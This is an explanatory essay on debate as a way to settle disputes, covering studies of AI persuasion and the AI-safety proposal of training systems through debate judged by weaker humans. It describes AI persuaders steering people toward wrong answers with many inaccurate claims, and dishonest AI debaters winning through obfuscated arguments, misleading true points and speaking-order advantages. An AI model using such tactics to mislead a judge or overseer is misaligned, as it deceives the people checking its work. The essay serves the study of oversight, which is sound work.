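| FRI's disagreement project | Participants hold their own view | No formal penalty | By 2030 for most cruxes, but not for the main question | Roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time |

Debate seems a poor choice where one of the other methods would work. If the council can safely test its bridge by parking loaded lorries on it, it should do that instead of hearing the contractor and the residents debate. If the question is whether traffic will double by 2030 and the decision can wait a few years, forecasters with good records are cheaper than a debate, and the council can check later whether they were right.

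These methods don't work for some questions. Nobody can rerun the start of a pandemic, and there is no set date when its origin will become known. Some decisions, such as whether to run a computer program tonight, can't wait for an experiment. An adversarial collaboration also needs opponents who are willing to work together, which is unlikely when one of them is about to lose a contract. Debate needs only someone to argue each side, and if nobody believes one of the answers, the organisers can assign someone to argue for it.

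The council could instead ask a single expert or a panel, which may well be better than a debate if the council knows whom to trust and the experts have no stake in the answer. Debate is more useful when the experts disagree, the council can't tell who is right, and the dispute depends on evidence that the council could understand if someone pointed it out. Even then, a referee should first have the two sides write out Mazur's lists of agreed and disputed facts, because they may find that they already agree on much of what they planned to argue about.

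## How far does skill at persuasion decide who wins?

Skill affects the result most when one side has much more of it than the other. Some of that skill helps the judge, because it is used to find and explain the evidence. The rest helps a false case as much as a true one.

### Skill that reveals and skill that misleads

A good advocate for the residents would find all six unfavourable reports on the bridge and explain to the council why the crack is dangerous. The same advocate might also sound more confident, recall figures faster or make the contractor look evasive, which would help persuade the council just as much if the bridge were safe. Wilf meant this second kind of skill when he suggested that Miller's fluency might have counted for more than the evidence about COVID-19.

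In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to measure the effects of arguing for right and wrong answers. People answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, who was either a person paid for winning them over or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

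| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct when steered to the right answer | Correct when steered to the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A paid person | 78% | 62% | 70% |
| The AI | 82% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders, so it helped quiz takers more when it was right and harmed them more when it was wrong. On average, people who talked to it did no better than people who worked alone. Quiz takers followed the AI about ten percentage points more often than they followed a person when the suggested answer was wrong, but only 3.5 points more often when it was right. The gap may be smaller for right answers partly because most people would have chosen them anyway, which left less room for persuasion.

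Quiz takers became harder to mislead over the ten questions. They followed the AI less and less when it argued for wrong answers, with no clear decline when it argued for right ones. A judge who hears a debater only once has no such chance to learn.

Skill at misleading roughly cancels out if both debaters have the same amount. Suppose the correct side wins 75% of debates between equally skilled opponents, which is odds of 3 to 1. Now suppose one debater is better, and would win three-quarters of debates on an evenly balanced question. If that advantage multiplies the odds, the correct side wins 90% of the time when the better debater argues for it, but only 50% when the weaker one does. If the better debater would win nine in ten evenly balanced debates, those figures become 96% and 25%, and their average falls to 61%.

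A council that holds one debate gets only one of those draws, but it could hold the debate again with the sides swapped. If the same person won both times, that would suggest the debaters' skill affected the result more than the facts about the bridge did.

### What an audience vote measures

Public debates such as the American series Intelligence Squared often count how many audience members change their vote. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) write in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* that this separates the effects of the conversation from the audience's prior leaning. A debate about AI shows that it does so only in part.

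On June 22, 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. According to the figures in the discussion of Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand and 64% agreed afterwards. Because the vote moved toward LeCun and Mitchell, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists them as the winners, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

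Equally persuasive teams could have produced this result. If each team had converted one in ten of the listeners who started on the other side, Bengio and Tegmark would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, ending on 63.6%, which rounds to the actual figure. At the same conversion rates, they would have won by the same margin if the audience had started at 33% in favour, and tied if it had started at 50%. Starting from 67%, they had to convert opponents at about twice the rate LeCun and Mitchell did to draw. In general, if a share *p* of the audience starts on one side and a fraction *r* of each camp switches, that side's vote changes by *r*(1 − 2*p*), which is negative whenever the side starts with a majority.

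The votes can't show whether this is what happened, because they give only the net change. A news item from Munk Debates (2023) reported that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but the totals would have been the same if 13% had switched one way and 10% the other. The voting system also failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. If 500 people replied, chance differences in who replied could easily have moved the result by three or four points.

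The swing also doesn't show who argued better. Von Wendt, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, thought LeCun and Mitchell's arguments were far weaker, but one commenter thought those two had made the best points.

The winner of a debate can depend on what the audience is asked. In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater, an AI system built for live debate, argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a former European champion. Natarajan won the vote and IBM conceded defeat, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). The organisers also asked which side had better enriched listeners' knowledge, as IBM's Noam Slonim describes in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) reported that more than half chose Project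 Debater and about 20% chose Natarajan.

Audiences respond to content as well as delivery. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) trained a program to predict the winners of 118 Intelligence Squared debates. The program was right 66% of the time when it used only features of the language, such as questions, pronouns and emotional words, and 74% of the time when it also estimated how strong each side's topics were. "Strong" here means persuasive to an audience. In a debate on the death penalty, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for abolition, whatever the right policy is. The debates had no established correct answers, so the result doesn't show that winners were right more often.

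### AI against champion debaters

Researchers can now use AI to test far greater differences in skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

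| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Two further sessions of four hours | 9.7 |
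| AI | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the most persuasive of them earned £1,000. After losing to the AI, they were coached by practising against it and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised about three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

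The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. That figure comes from only 13 group averages, and slowing the AI down may have changed other things besides the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why claims help. Each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that moves a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a good case.

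Policy debaters who speak very fast have a similar advantage, although theirs, unlike the AI's, depends partly on a rule that treats unanswered claims as true. A fixed word limit for each side, as in Rootclaim's new format, would remove much of this advantage.

The experiment probably exaggerates the AI's lead over debaters who can speak instead of type. The human debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute including time to read and think, while ordinary speech runs at around 150. The researchers also disabled pasting, so nobody could use prepared text.

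The length of messages may matter less than their content. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. It lost most of its effect when the researchers told it to argue without evidence, but not when they told it to be brief, which roughly halved the length of its messages. A shorter message can keep the best evidence, and on this subject the evidence was on the AI's side.

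Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a debate judge usually decides straight after the arguments, when the effect is largest.

### More claims, and more false ones

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, it matters how many of them are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of claims in three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 AI models. An AI with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample.

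Methods that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Telling a model to concentrate on information increased its persuasive effect by 27% compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. But with that instruction, only 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using a program trained to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. However, training models to copy successful conversations made their claims more accurate, though not clearly more persuasive.

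Under the most persuasive combination of methods, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. A listener therefore heard about three times the average number of accurate claims and about seven times the average number of inaccurate ones.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods were apparently a by-product of making so many claims, but listeners didn't penalise them either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, which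 is a reason for caution about Project Debater's success at enriching knowledge.

### When an equal opponent answers

The persuaders in these experiments had no opponent, so the results show how a skilled advocate can sway a listener when only one side speaks, as in consultancy. An equally fast and well-informed opponent could have challenged the false claims. Talking more may also help less when both sides speak. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of words and turns each side used didn't predict who won Intelligence Squared debates, although time limits kept those differences small. Winners addressed more of the points their opponents raised during the discussion, usually to challenge them.

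In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four AI models debate each other on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first asked each model the same questions repeatedly and in different words, and treated a consistent answer as its belief. In the debates, each side had three turns of about 200 words, so neither could win by writing more, and a weaker model judged. The models won more often when they argued for what they appeared to believe.

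The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But another model compared the arguments without knowing who wrote them or what the writer believed, and it rated arguments against a debater's apparent belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments that matched it.

The judge's own views could explain both results. On any given dilemma, it chose the same answer in about 85% of debates, regardless of which debater argued for it. One dilemma is whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. The debaters and the AI judge probably all start out against the bribe, so a debater who argues against it is defending both its apparent belief and the easier side, and can win with a worse argument. Because the dilemmas have no ground truth, the experiment can't separate the advantage of agreeing with the judge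 from an advantage of sincerity, or show whether skill misled the judge. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with known answers, in which making AI debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate.

Letting the debaters choose sides may not reveal what they think. When Carro and colleagues described a judge with the opposite view, the models often chose to defend the judge's position instead of their own.

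Speaking order mattered too. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models. The second debater could answer the first one's latest argument and always had the last word. The researchers also ran debates in which both sides wrote each round at the same time and saw the other's argument only afterwards. This removes the second speaker's advantage, but it prevents immediate replies, and those replies made verdicts more accurate in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. Organisers who want to keep them can run each debate twice, swapping who goes first, and treat a verdict that changes with the order as a tie.

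## How is a debate between AI systems meant to help a weaker judge?

AI debate is meant to reduce a question that the judge can't answer to one small point that the judge can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to supervise directly.

People can supervise an AI system on some tasks by showing it what to do, such as how to label a photograph. They may not be able to make a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can tell whether it has done one. With a long proof or a large computer program, even looking at the finished work may not help, because it may contain a mistake too subtle for them to notice. Another AI system could point out the mistake, but its criticism might also be wrong, and so might the reply to that criticism. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until the judge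 knows enough to decide.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

The judge might be told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The debates are needed only for training. Afterwards, people can ask one of the systems a question and take its first answer, because it has learned to give answers that hold up under an opponent's criticism.

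Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska. The debate should therefore end when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure much earlier.

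The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a liar will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie. Training should then lead both systems to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This outcome would be an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither system could do better by changing only its own strategy.

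The claim has to be tested in each setting. It fails in the invented tournament round, where false claims took less time to make than to refute, so an AI debate needs rules that make lies easy to refute.

### Finding the error in a long sum

Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and has time for just a few additions. The question is what 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8 and 6 add up to. The answer is 64, and both debaters know it, but Alice says 74. The rules require her to support any total by giving the sum of each half of the numbers it covers.

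1. Alice says that the first four numbers add up to 33 and the last four to 41. The judge confirms that 33 and 41 make 74.
2. Bob says that 41 is wrong.
3. Alice says that 14 and 3 make 17, and that 8 and 6 make 24. The judge confirms that 17 and 24 make 41.
4. Bob says that 24 is wrong. The judge adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and Alice loses.

Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but she couldn't have hidden it. If the total is false, either at least one half is false or the halves don't add up to the total, which the judge would notice at once. Bob knows the real sums, so he can always pick a false half. If Alice had said 64, Bob would have had to dispute a true number, and the last addition would have proved her right.

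The judge did three additions instead of the seven needed to add the whole list. Doubling the list adds only one more addition for the judge, so 1,024 numbers would take ten instead of 1,023, and about a million would take twenty.

The judge never checked that the first four numbers add up to 33, and relied on Bob to object if they didn't. The verdict shows only that 74 is wrong, because Bob could have opened with 65 and still won by exposing Alice's error. Alice's best opening was 64, which no objection could defeat, and over many games she should learn to give it. The method is therefore better at teaching debaters to give correct answers than at proving that the winner of a particular debate is right.

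Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count the prime numbers below an enormous limit. The judge only adds, subtracts and, at the end, checks whether a single number is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a later variant in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to one faulty step. For a computation with a million steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits.

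This method suits sums because everyone agrees on how the parts combine. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works when the judge has to combine different kinds of evidence. For example, there is no agreed formula for turning the size of a crack, the weight of traffic and a repair history into a verdict on the council's bridge.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. If a very strong program recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can reply with its best countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on to the end of the game. The novice then only has to check that both copies followed the rules and count the score.

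The novice sees only one game, which shows a tiny part of what makes the move good or bad. Even if every position allowed only ten moves and a game lasted only twenty, there would be 100 billion billion possible games. One game is still good evidence, but only if both sides play optimally, or at least very well. In that case, if the losing side had a better reply, it would have played it.

Irving and colleagues make this more precise using *complexity theory*, the study of how much computation different problems need. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If that power is two, doubling the length of the question quadruples the running time. By contrast, searching every possible game takes *exponential* time, since each extra move multiplies the number of games.

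| What the judge hears | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Questions the judge can work out alone | P |
| An answer with supporting evidence | Questions whose answers the judge can check | NP |
| An answer, then one objection | Questions where the right answer survives every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| Alternating statements, with more rounds for longer questions | Questions that depend on replies to replies, many levels deep | PSPACE |

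A sudoku illustrates NP because it may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. A claim that White can force a win in a long board game is harder to check, because a list of winning moves proves nothing if Black could have replied differently. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply. In a debate, Black chooses the reply most damaging to White's claim, so the judge needs to see only that one.

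Irving and colleagues show that, with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE, while a judge who checks one adviser's answer is limited to NP. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it took exponential time. For example, a computer can count primes by checking the numbers one at a time and storing only the running count.

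Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but such beliefs are hard to prove. The more famous question of whether NP is larger than P was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

The theorem assumes that the judge never gets the last small step wrong and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The assumption about computing power turned out to matter a great deal. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) recount in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that a real debater can produce an *obfuscated argument*, whose error neither side can find, and that later theorists changed the rules to deal with such arguments.

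### An experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper included one small experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two AI players saw the whole image, but the judge, an image-recognition program, did not. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the handwriting until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then chose the digit that best fitted those pixels.

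Irving and colleagues had trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels. They compared its accuracy on random pixels with the share of images on which the honest player won:

| Condition | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate, liar not tied to one wrong digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, liar names one wrong digit at the start | 88.9% | 85.2% |

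The middle row is the closest comparison with the judge alone, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits. In the last row, the judge compared only two digits at a time. That test was still demanding, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any wrong digit won. The large difference between the two debate conditions shows how much it helps the judge when the dishonest debater must commit to one digit.

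Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. For example, the liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player couldn't disprove the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

The experiment tested whether an honest player could beat an opponent telling the best available lies, but not whether training would make a system honest. The players were not trained, and picked pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge. The researchers decided in advance which player would be honest. The players knew more than the judge, as a more capable AI system might, but they used no language and could not misreport a pixel. The researchers did not compare debate with a single adviser choosing all the pixels, so the results don't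 show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

Irving and colleagues also tried a similar game informally with people. Two debaters saw a photo of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to a judge who hadn't seen the photo. In their example, Alice honestly points to the cat's green eye, and Bob calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. The argument narrows until they disagree about one pixel, which Alice reveals. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie once players knew the game, but they left a formal test to later work.

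### How AI debate differs from a tournament

In the 2018 design, both systems choose what to argue and can even agree, so neither has to defend a false answer. A tournament instead assigns each team a side. The digit experiment did require one player to lie, but only to test whether lying could win.

The two debaters can also be copies of the same system, which makes them equally skilled. Speaking order can still give one side an advantage. To offset this, the debaters can make their statements simultaneously or repeat the debate in reverse order. Irving and colleagues also suggest giving one side extra points, as Go does for the player who moves second.

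The systems learn from so many debates that a single wrong verdict does little harm. If honest answers beat every kind of lie 60% of the time, training rewards honesty even though the judge is wrong in 40% of debates. But if one kind of lie wins more than half the time, training will teach the systems to use it.

Unlike a tournament team, an AI debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's claims. This removes the advantage of a Gish gallop, in which a debater makes more claims than the opponent can answer, but a debater with a good case could also lose over one minor error. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. A debater who says that at least seven of ten studies are sound shouldn't lose because the opponent finds one bad study.

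Finally, a debater who switches arguments loses. If Alice had responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali by changing her recommendation from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won even if Hawaii was the best choice, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. In training, this rule gives Alice a reason to recommend Hawaii from the start.

### How should the judge decide?

A judge who is told to reward useful truths still has to decide what to do with claims they can't check. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2020) argued that the obvious rules all fail.

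The simplest rule is for the judge to vote for the answer that seems most likely to be true. Early in training, the debaters learn very little from this. Suppose Bob says that the eight numbers add up to 64 and that the two halves add up to 33 and 31. The judge can't check either half and knows that Bob is often wrong, so breaking down the total doesn't help Bob, and he doesn't learn to do it. Even catching Alice in a lie barely helps him, because his own answer is probably wrong too.

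A different problem arises late in training if Alice always answers first. She will usually take the correct answer and leave Bob with a false one. A judge who notices this will distrust Bob's objections, and Alice will then have little reason to support her answers or keep them true.

The school-debating rule that unanswered claims count as true doesn't work either, because it rewards whoever speaks last.

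Demski also considered a rule that the first debater to state a provable falsehood loses. Under that rule, Alice can say 74 and refuse to give the halves. She can then attack the details in Bob's answer without giving him any to attack. Demski wrote a mock debate in which the first AI wins this way while the second complains that the game is broken.

Paul Christiano, one of the three inventors of AI debate, replied the next day that the judge's trust should depend on how much of the debate is left. When no time remains, the judge should rely on their own best guess. If nobody challenges a claim while there is still time, the judge should assume that the debater could have defended it in the time remaining. In the sum, the judge can check the total of two numbers directly. The judge can trust an unchallenged total of four numbers if there was time to split it into pairs, and an unchallenged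 total of eight if there was time to split it twice.

The judge then doesn't trust a claim made in the last statement merely because nobody answered it. Christiano added that a debater who justifies an answer should beat one who neither gives a justification nor challenges the opponent's. Alice can no longer win by refusing to discuss the halves. She has to dispute one of Bob's halves, and she will lose if he is right.

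Christiano also pointed Demski to the rules his team at OpenAI had used in debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this work from late 2019. When the debaters disagreed about a claim within an argument, they held a shorter debate about that claim, and its winner won the whole debate. In one example, a dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, and then to those between 5 and 10. The judge has to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so anyone caught lying loses.

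### What the reply leaves open

Christiano acknowledged that his assumption about unchallenged claims is false at the start of training, when a debater may fail to notice an error. Barnes and colleagues argue that assuming one honest debater does no harm under optimal play, since how the judge responds when both sides lie doesn't change the best strategy. But they hadn't worked out how the assumption would affect training, where both sides may be wrong for a long time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael still described the question of how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that improves the model as somewhat underexplored.

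Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, suggested first training the systems on human debates, so that they don't have to discover good arguments from wins and losses alone. This is easier with today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing before they debate. Kosoy also preferred yes-or-no questions with assigned sides, which would give the judge no reason to trust the first speaker more. Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce the problem, but worried that many useful questions have no simple yes-or-no answer.

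A harder problem is that, even with very good debaters, two conflicting answers may both survive every challenge that fits into the debate. For example, "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe" could both survive three rounds if the decisive evidence would come up only in the fifth. Christiano said that what a judge should infer in such cases was "basically the open research question", though he didn't think it was holding up the experiments. Irving and colleagues had proposed rewarding a debater who shows that the question is too hard to settle in the time available, but they noted that people might not know when a debater should have admitted this and didn't.

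Demski later argued in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that debate reaches PSPACE only if judges accept claims about large computations until someone refutes them. If judges assess each claim on its merits, debate reaches only NP, although the opponent still helps by exposing misleading arguments. Demski proposed scoring each statement separately. A debater would gain one point for a convincing refutation and lose two for being refuted, so conceding would often be better than defending a lie. After a discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Demski agreed that the essay gave little reason to prefer this scoring.

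The AI company Anthropic (2023) later tried a design that doesn't require the debate to narrow to one point. Its judge reads the whole exchange and learns through training which kinds of argument lead to accurate decisions. Anthropic expected this design to be less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take an enormous amount of work to resolve and others might be impossible.

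## When would an AI debate reward the wrong answer?

Debaters who play perfectly give the answer that the judge will end up believing, which isn't always the true one. The judge may believe a false answer because time runs out, because the flaw in the argument for it is too hard to find, or because the judge makes mistakes that a debater can predict. Most solutions theorists have proposed since 2019 work only for some kinds of argument.

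### A bridge with four cables

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the time limit with a simple model called *feature debate*. The world is a list of facts, called features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing a fixed maximum number of features each. They gain nothing by lying about a feature, because the judge can check one and penalise a lie. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly on what the debaters reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief does better.

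Suppose the council's bridge is safe only if all four of its cables are sound, and each cable has an even chance of being sound. In fact, all four are. Each debater can reveal two features. The honest debater reveals two sound cables, while the opponent reveals the colour of the paint and the age of the railings. The judge now believes there is a 25% chance that the other two cables are sound and the bridge is safe. That belief is 75 points away from the true answer, 100%, but only 25 points away from "certainly unsafe", 0%. If the debaters can give any number, both should say 25%.

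With four turns each, the honest debater could have revealed all the cables. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate finds the truth if each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant features. With one turn fewer, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

But this judge learns nothing from what the debaters leave out. One broken cable would prove the bridge unsafe, so an opponent who talks about paint instead probably has no broken cable to show. A judge who reasoned like Glazer and Rubinstein's listener would conclude that the bridge is safe.

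That reasoning is less useful when each new fact reverses the meaning of the previous one. Suppose a letter revokes a will, a later letter withdraws the revocation, a third cancels the withdrawal, and so on. Such letters are rare, so after each one the judge is confident that there are no more. The judge's belief swings from one extreme to the other with each letter, so the debater who speaks last wins.

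A debater can also stall by making points that are true but misleading. The opponent might point out that the foundry that made the cables once recalled a faulty batch. The honest debater then has to use a turn to show that these cables came from a different batch, and the judge is no closer to an answer than before. Some misleading points take several turns to answer. A penalty for lying wouldn't help, because everything the opponent said was true.

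Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes with the speaking order. If the judge ends at 30% when one side speaks last and at 70% when the other does, at least one of those results is off by 20 points or more, whatever the truth is. But a debate can pass this test and still be inaccurate. In the bridge example, the order makes no difference and the error is 75 points.

Debate is easier to analyse when the pieces of evidence are independent, because the judge can multiply their Bayes factors. Each debater should then present the strongest evidence first. A side with many small pieces of evidence is still at a disadvantage. Suppose one side has factors of 10, 5 and 2, and the other has one factor of 4 and four factors of 3. All the evidence together favours the second side by 324 to 100. If each side can present only two pieces, the judge favours the first side by 50 to 12.

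### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In feature debate, both debaters know everything, but real debaters don't. This caused a problem in the human debates that Barnes and colleagues studied at OpenAI. A dishonest debater could break an easy question into many harder ones, so that both debaters knew there was a mistake somewhere but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano described these *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Nobody had set out to produce them, which suggests that AI debaters might also discover them in training.

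*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. If a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't find the factors, and no fast method for finding them is known.

Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. He picks a range at random, and Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges. After six rounds, Bob has a one in a million chance of having picked the range with the false statement every time.

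In the debate about the sum of eight numbers, Bob could always tell which half was wrong by adding it up himself. Here he can't. The judge also can't simply take his word that there is a flaw somewhere, because if the number were prime, the judge could hear the same argument from an honest debater and the same complaint from a dishonest opponent.

A judge who let Bob present the result of the quick test would get this question right. But a debater who senses that something is wrong with a long safety analysis may have no such test to present.

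### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make Alice write out every step of her reasoning. Bob then points to a step, and a person judges that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses this approach as the basis of *doubly-efficient debate*, which is designed for debaters with realistic computing power. One debater argues that the answer is yes and the other that it is no, while a verifier applies the rules and can put questions to people.

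"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes. If the solution takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, so for a million steps the extra factor is about 20. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the solution is. For example, a person could help train an AI system to write legal contracts by reading only a few sentences of each. The result holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, and a version of it covers people who don't always give the same answer to the same question.

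These rules defeat Alice's argument about the prime number, because she would have to write out a check of up to about 10³⁰⁰ possible factors. But they also exclude honest arguments that are too long to write out. The AI systems must be able to produce reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. For a large computer program, that means documenting how and why every part works, including the parts nobody disputes.

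Brown-Cohen and colleagues later calculated how much of such a record the judge must read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that a judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest debater plays perfectly. For a computation with *s* steps, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, so doubling the length of the computation adds one bit. The first log₂ *s* bits identify the step Bob disputes, and the other three give Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on.

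The judge can't get by with reading many fewer bits than this. Each bit can at most double the number of places the judge might look, so if the answer depends on a million facts, the judge needs to read about 20 bits. About 23 are enough for a million-step computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any question that debate can settle efficiently.

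This result is reassuring about how much human time debate needs, but it counts only the bits to be judged, not how hard they are to judge. It's simple to check whether one gate in a circuit gave the right output, but a lawyer may need all morning to decide whether one paragraph of a contract is fair. The calculation also assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

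### Betting on each claim

The *prover–estimator protocol* of 2025 keeps arguments short by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each one is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

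Suppose Alice makes ten claims, and one is false but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a person judged it immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average she would gain nothing. Hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help Alice unless she knows which claim is false.

Alice also gets a starting reward when Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer. If Bob estimates well, she can earn this reward regularly only by being right. Bob can't win by doubting everything. If he gives a true claim 60%, an honest Alice can pick it and gain 0.4. He might delay her gain by giving consistently low probabilities for several rounds. The rewards therefore grow each round, so that the final human judgement outweighs her earlier losses.

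Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game:

- **An honest prover can win.** This holds against any estimator, provided Alice can break the question into claims that she knows the answers to and the argument is stable, in a sense defined below.
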